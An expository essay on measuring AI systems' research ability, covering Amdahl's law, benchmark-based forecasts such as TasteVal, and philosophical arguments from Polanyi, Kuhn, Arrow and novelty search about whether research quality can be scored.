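Uplift on one part of research can be enormous without changing the whole very much. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 go on coding and running experiments and 40 on deciding what to do and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and experiments 100 times as fast, they take 0.6 hours. The whole project then takes 40.6 hours, so it is about 2.5 times as fast.

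| Speed-up of the 60 hours | Speed-up of the 40 hours | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 2.2 |
| 100 | None | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | None | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 21.7 |

Once coding is 100 times as fast, making it ten times faster again saves about half an hour, while doubling the speed of the other work saves 20 hours. Benchmarks that mainly test coding would continue to record progress even after faster coding had almost stopped mattering.

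The law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but a researcher with cheap experiments may run all five candidates instead of spending a day choosing between them. Anthropic's code figures suggest that something like this has happened. If coding had been half the job and every project still needed the same amount of code per hour of thought, code output could at most have doubled, but it grew eightfold. Some of the extra code must therefore replace other work, or be longer or less useful than before. Running more experiments to save thinking time works less well when experiments are expensive, as they are in most laboratories.

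Cotra works in the opposite direction, using faster progress at Anthropic to estimate how much its researchers have sped up. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to be four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because new methods become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

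These figures depend heavily on the starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers, methods must improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers must be about 3.2 times as fast, before any adjustment for harder problems. But if Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, Amdahl's law implies that at most a tenth of the original work is still done at its old speed. AI would have to be helping with judgement as well as coding, or researchers would have to be using less judgement.

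### How scores enter forecasts

Forecasters need to know how fast each part of research is improving, and they often take the rate from a benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with TasteVal, which measures how efficiently an AI model uses computing time to reach an expert's result. They put its trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They report that this raised the forecast probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In that scenario, better research judgement alone is enough to make AI progress accelerate without limit. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

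They make these results conditional on TasteVal reflecting experimental judgement in frontier AI research and on its recent trend continuing. The first condition is doubtful because much frontier research lacks the clear score and quick feedback of TasteVal's tasks. The forecast also depends on their assumption that models improve as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, and on the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its assumptions about how much progress speeds up when judgement improves. The 88% is conditional on all of this, so the event's actual probability could be much lower.

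It is also a large assumption that the trend will continue. Doubling every 3.0 months means a sixteenfold improvement in a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.7 months, which would mean about a 130-fold improvement, to 5.0 months, which would mean about a fivefold one. TasteVal's performance multiplier, which ignores speed, has grown by a factor of only about 1.8 a year, so a forecaster who used it would expect far less change.

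There is still a serious case that AI's judgement will improve quickly. The best model on TasteVal already uses computing time more efficiently than the benchmark's human experts, and on SnyderBench, newer models usually beat a leading political scientist's study designs, which earlier models rarely did. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

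However, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the agents in the shadow evaluations kept pursuing failing approaches for days. Owen and Bye found that two leading models recovered at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented. But these tests measure agents working alone. A model can fail all of them and still speed up a researcher who rejects its bad ideas. This may explain how Anthropic's research could accelerate while agents still wrote poor papers.

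The disagreement is largely about the rate of improvement. Suppose AI has reduced the coding in the 100-hour project to 0.6 hours but has not sped up the 40 hours of judgement. Over the next year, speeding up the judgement by 1.8 times would make the whole project about 4.4 times as fast as it was originally, while speeding it up sixteenfold would make the project about 32 times as fast.

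## Whether open-ended research ability can be measured at all

Every method of scoring research leaves something out, and some critics conclude that nobody can measure open-ended research ability. This conclusion can mean three different things:

1. No program or written rule can measure it, so people have to use their judgement.
2. Nobody can measure it while the work is new, because the value of the work becomes clear only later.
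3. Nobody can measure it at all, because there is no definite quantity to measure.

The first claim allows for accurate ratings by experts, and the second for accurate ratings by historians. Only the third rules out both, but people often defend it with arguments that support only the first or second.

It also matters whether evaluators want to judge a single result or a researcher's ability. They may misjudge one paper badly and still be able to tell from fifty papers which of two researchers is better, provided that their mistakes don't all favour the same researcher.

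### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know many things they cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they need practice at the bedside to recognize it. A witness may fail to recognize a suspect in a photograph and then pick the same person out of a line-up.

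Bisht and colleagues apply this idea to the laboratory. An experienced researcher may notice that a result looks too clean or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to fully explain why. If research judgement consists partly of this kind of knowledge, a rubric will always miss some of it. The rubrics that Lee and colleagues wrote with scientists missed a quarter of the same scientists' criticisms of quality and impact.

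But most of Polanyi's examples are of people who recognize things reliably. Even if a doctor struggles to explain how she reaches a diagnosis, an examiner can test her by showing her 200 patients whose diseases other tests have confirmed and counting how often she is right.

Polanyi's argument doesn't fully establish even the first claim. It implies that an expert can't write down the rule, but a program can learn from examples instead, as face-recognition programs do. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The model did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites, a family of crystalline compounds. The failed attempts contained knowledge that the published papers had left out, and a program could use it.

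A learned judge is still risky for open-ended research, because it is trained only on past work and may fail on new kinds of work. The chemists could also check the model by running the reactions. Research judgement often lacks such a check, because no laboratory test can confirm that a question was worth asking. This makes it harder to measure than medical skill, where a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, even if both are equally hard to put into words.

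### Criteria that conflict

Without an independent check, evaluators have to rely on what experts think, and experts can disagree for good reasons. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five qualities that scientists want in a theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with observations.
- **Consistency:** it fits together and fits other accepted theories.
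- **Scope:** it explains more than it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new findings.

Kuhn agreed with traditional philosophers that these criteria are vital, but argued that they don't settle every choice, because each is imprecise and they often conflict.

The choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy shows both problems. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. Which system was simpler depended on what an astronomer wanted to do. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but to explain the general pattern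 of its motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

Even accuracy can favor either of two competing theories, depending on which observations are considered. The oxygen theory of combustion explained how the weights of substances change in reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree without breaking any rule of science.

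This is a strong argument for the first claim, since no formula can determine how much weight each criterion deserves. Kuhn did not accept the third claim. He objected when critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology, and he argued that when the criteria do not settle a question, it is reasonable to trust the collective judgement of trained scientists. He also chose some of the hardest cases in history, in which each theory had strengths. Evaluators of AI research usually face easier cases, such as a paper that reports invented numbers, which is bad however much weight a reader gives to simplicity.

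A mathematical argument goes further than Kuhn. Marcoci and Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, discuss the philosopher Samir Okasha's use of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Suppose there are three theories, X, Y and Z:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
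| Simplicity | Y | Z | X |
| Scope | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three criteria rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. A majority vote therefore goes round in a circle and produces no winner. Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
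- If every criterion prefers X to Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

This seems to support the third claim, because it suggests that there is no overall quality for a judge to detect. Marcoci and Nguyen reply by drawing on what Kuhn wrote about the subjective part of theory choice. The theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't record how much better one theory is than another. If judges can say that one theory is far more accurate than another and only slightly less simple, they can weigh the two differences against each other, which Arrow's voters don't have the information to do. And a method that fails for some sets of rankings may work for most of the sets that evaluators meet. If one paper is better than another on every criterion, evaluators don't need to weigh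 the criteria against each other.

Some disagreements also have a right answer. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to calling such criteria "values". Two people can hold different values without either being wrong. But experts who disagree about whether an experiment will work disagree about a fact, so at least one of them is wrong, and running the experiment can show who was right.

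How much experts disagree depends on the field and the question. When judges compare two items, chance agreement is 50%. In the data that Bao and colleagues examined, conference reviewers agreed on 61% of pairs of papers. Baig and colleagues estimate 77% agreement on their pairs of AI safety proposals. Human graders in SnyderBench, a test of political science proposals, showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which researchers were likely to agree. They did so because human judgement was the only standard they had, and it is a poor one where people disagree. Still, agreement is sometimes well above chance, which counts against the view that research quality is meaningless everywhere.

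### Objectives that mislead a search

Another argument is that aiming at a score can hinder discovery. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that setting an ambitious goal can make it harder to achieve. The first chapter, *Questioning Objectives* (2015), argues that this happens because the steps that lead to great discoveries often seem unrelated to them. Early electronic computers, for example, relied on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. A committee that funded only work that seemed to lead towards a computer might have rejected the vacuum tube.

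Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on simulated robots. They used evolutionary search, in which a program makes small random changes to a population of robot controllers and keeps the better ones. The usual way to evolve a robot that can escape from a maze is to reward robots for getting closer to the exit. But the walls can make this reward misleading, as in this invented maze:

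| Robot's position | Straight-line distance to exit | Distance it still has to travel |
|---|---|---|
| In a dead end beside the exit | 2 metres | 48 metres |
| At the start | 10 metres | 40 metres |
| On the correct route | 15 metres | 30 metres |

Straight-line distance ranks the robots in exactly the wrong order. A search that keeps the closest robots will keep those in the dead end and discard the only one making progress. Lehman and Stanley call such objectives deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, which a person can escape only by first pushing their fingers further in.

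Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program describes each robot's behaviour in numbers, such as the place where it stopped, and calculates its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours so far:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, novelty search gives almost no reward for stopping there, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. It found successful robots in significantly fewer trials than the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. It also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further.

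This is good evidence that a reasonable score can mislead a search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley add that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful a score based on it is for guiding a search. The agents in the shadow evaluations may have had this problem. If an agent judges its draft by how close it is to a finished paper, adding a caveat will seem better than starting again, which would seem to set it back.

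But the experiments don't show that nobody can measure success. Lehman and Stanley knew that novelty search had worked because they could see which robots reached the exit and how far the walking robots went. The objective was still a good measure of the final result, even though it guided the search badly. Their argument therefore supports a version of the second claim, that scores for unfinished work can mislead, but not the third.

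The argument is also weaker for science than for mazes. A simulated robot can behave in only so many ways, and the experimenters chose which differences would count as novel. A laboratory could run new but useless experiments forever, so a scientist who looks for novelty needs some sense of which novelties are interesting. Lehman and Stanley warn that novelty search does not solve every problem.

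### Recognition that comes late

The second claim is most convincing when experts reject a finding that later turns out to be important. The standard example is Dan Shechtman's discovery of a crystal with five-fold symmetry, which experts thought was impossible. The rule against such symmetry was right, but it applies only to crystals whose pattern repeats at regular intervals. Shechtman's material was a quasicrystal, which is ordered but doesn't repeat in that way.

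The hostility lasted several years, much less than the 29 he waited for a Nobel Prize. A benchmark that scored his work after ten years might have scored it correctly, but by then the AI systems being compared would be long out of date.

Other rejected findings stay rejected. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi describes simple experiments, published in 1947 by the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh, that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could pass on up to a hundred electron volts of energy. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

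At the time, the two cases looked much alike. In each, a competent scientist had reported a result that conflicted with accepted theory, and most colleagues dismissed it. Shechtman's story is famous because he was right, while few people remember the findings that experts dismissed correctly. Famous cases therefore can't show how often expert judgement fails. To find out, someone would have to follow a large sample of findings for decades, including forgotten ones.

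Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work, and thought the risk necessary to keep out cranks. He also saw that originality is especially hard to judge because two of the standards scientists use conflict. They expect a finding to be plausible, which favours work that fits current beliefs, but they also reward surprise, and an original finding is surprising partly because it fits those beliefs poorly.

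This matters for benchmarks because it makes mistakes fall more heavily on some systems than on others. Suppose that experts immediately recognize 80% of good conventional results but only 20% of good unconventional ones, and that two AI systems produce the following:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good conventional results | 20 | 10 |
| Good unconventional results | 0 | 15 |
| All good results | 20 | 25 |
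| Good results that experts recognize at once | 16 | 11 |

System B does more good research, but System A gets the higher score. Collecting more results wouldn't correct this, because the experts' mistakes would continue to favour A.

Evaluators could correct the scores if they knew both recognition rates. They would divide B's eight recognized conventional results by 0.8 and its three unconventional ones by 0.2, for a total of 25. But an estimate based on only three recognized results is unreliable. About a third of the time, experts would by chance recognize either at most one of the 15 unconventional results, making the estimate for these 5 or lower, or at least five, making it 25 or higher. Evaluators would also have to decide which results count as unconventional, and estimate the rates from older research whose value is now clear.

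Some research is recognized late for reasons that have little to do with the researcher's ability. Polanyi recalls that in January 1945, a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published it forty years earlier. Within months, the first atomic bomb exploded, which Polanyi regarded as an application of the theory. Yet physicists had recognized the theory's scientific importance long before. A test of research ability needs to measure scientific importance much more than technical usefulness, because a fair test of skill would not credit researchers for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

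### Rankings and amounts

Even when experts agree about which system is better, they may not be able to say how much better. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero degrees Celsius isn't the absence of heat. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as scales of length and duration do.

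Benchmark scores look like ratio scales, and as counts of completed tasks they are. They may be only ordinal as measures of ability. Suppose that a developer releases one model a year and all three take the same test:

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Second | 60% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 4 | 20% |

The odds are the share solved divided by the share failed. All three columns rank the models in the same order, but the third model is twice as good as the first by tasks solved and six times as good by odds, and it fails one-third as often. The share of tasks solved rises by 20 points each year, so progress looks steady, but the odds rise by 0.83 and then by 2.5, so progress seems to accelerate. The test results don't show which description fits the models' ability.

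Rescaling the scores on one task preserves how systems rank on that task, but the ranking across several tasks can depend on how their scores are combined. If one system scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two tasks and another scores 0.5 on both, the first has the higher ordinary average (0.55 against 0.5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.5 against 0.42). Anyone who ranks systems by an average is therefore assuming something about how large the differences between scores are.

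Some critics argue that AI capability as a whole has no good scale. Their main examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizons. The index has risen roughly linearly, with a somewhat steeper slope since 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. The critics think both show much the same progress on different scales. On METR's tasks, the time horizon doubles with each rise of about six percentage points in the share of tasks that models complete, so steady gains in that share become exponential gains in the horizon.

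Treating time horizons as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On that reading, a routine update added about seven hours of capability, more than all previous AI research had achieved, which few people would claim. The critics suggest that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

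The index avoids this problem but has another. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. These distances come from the choice of formula rather than the models' behaviour, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well. People also keep writing new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of progress.

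The critics' case is strong against claims about how fast capability is growing, including those that forecasters use in their models. It is much weaker against rankings, so it supports only a narrow version of the third claim. Research ability may have no single true amount, but evaluators can often still tell which of two systems has more of it. The critics recommend asking narrower questions with natural units, such as what a model costs or how many security incidents it causes.

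### Three positions and what would count against them

Jaffe and Sherburn take the narrower approach with TasteVal, their benchmark of experimental judgement. They separate this part of research from the rest and score it by what the experiments achieve. Their compute multiplier compares hours of computing time, which have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one run took half as long as another. They chose to define half the time as "twice the taste", and they illustrate this with a run that has a multiplier of 2 for computing time and 1.5 for final performance. They also state that the multiplier depends on the tasks, the budget, the model that writes the code and the skill of the human experts, and that changing any of these could change the trend.

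This position assumes that experimental judgement is worth knowing about separately. It would be weakened if models that scored high on experimental judgement did no better on whole projects, even when someone else chose the question and a good programmer wrote the code. It would also be weakened if the ranking of models changed whenever the designers used new tasks of the same kind. A low score for choosing problems would not refute it, because Jaffe and Sherburn do not claim to measure that skill.

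Kirgis and colleagues, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, prefer to study a few projects in depth. In their shadow evaluations, AI agents work on an open-ended research question, and people who have spent months on the same question grade the results. They argue that this resembles how AI may speed up research, with scientists handing whole projects to agents and deciding whether the results are useful. A drawback is that the method requires human judgement at every step, from choosing the papers to reading the logs. They present it as a complement to automatic scoring and blind review, and hope that researchers will use all three.

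Their approach depends on careful experts reaching similar verdicts for similar reasons. If other specialists read the same papers and logs without knowing who wrote them, and half recommended acceptance, the original grades would mean little. Another test would include some good human papers that answer the same question by a different method. If the original authors rejected those as firmly as the agents' papers, their grades would reflect loyalty to their own method. Other experts can already carry out part of the first test with the materials the team has released.

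Hall and Myers, who created SnyderBench, raise the possibility that the quality of a research question is not a meaningful concept in a field such as political science. This is the third claim, limited to one skill in some fields. They think research designs are easier to compare, and they don't claim to know whether the worry about questions is right. In one version of that worry, a good question is what the economist Alex Imas might call a relational good, something people value because a human made it.

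Their own experiment is some evidence against that version. The graders preferred Jim Snyder's questions to those of most models without knowing which proposals came from a model. They may have recognized a human style, but they could not have been rewarding a human name. Their consistent preference for one source also suggests that they were responding to something in the proposals, even though they disagreed about particular pairs.

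A direct test would have two groups of political scientists, with no contact between them, discuss the same 100 pairs of questions and choose the better question in each pair. If discussion only makes people conform to whoever argues best, the two groups should agree on about 50 pairs, and on between 40 and 60 in about 95% of such tests. Agreement on 77 would be strong evidence that both groups were responding to something in the questions themselves.

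The participants' agreement might still reflect a fashion they all learned in graduate school. Polanyi's account of scientific opinion suggests a way to check. He argued that each scientist can judge only a small part of science, including some neighbouring fields, and that these overlaps link standards across the whole of science. The organizers could therefore add a third group, of economists and historians who know the subject but didn't train as political scientists. If this group chose the same questions, fashion within political science would be a less likely explanation. If it agreed with the others no more often than expected by chance, Hall and Myers's worry would look much more serious.
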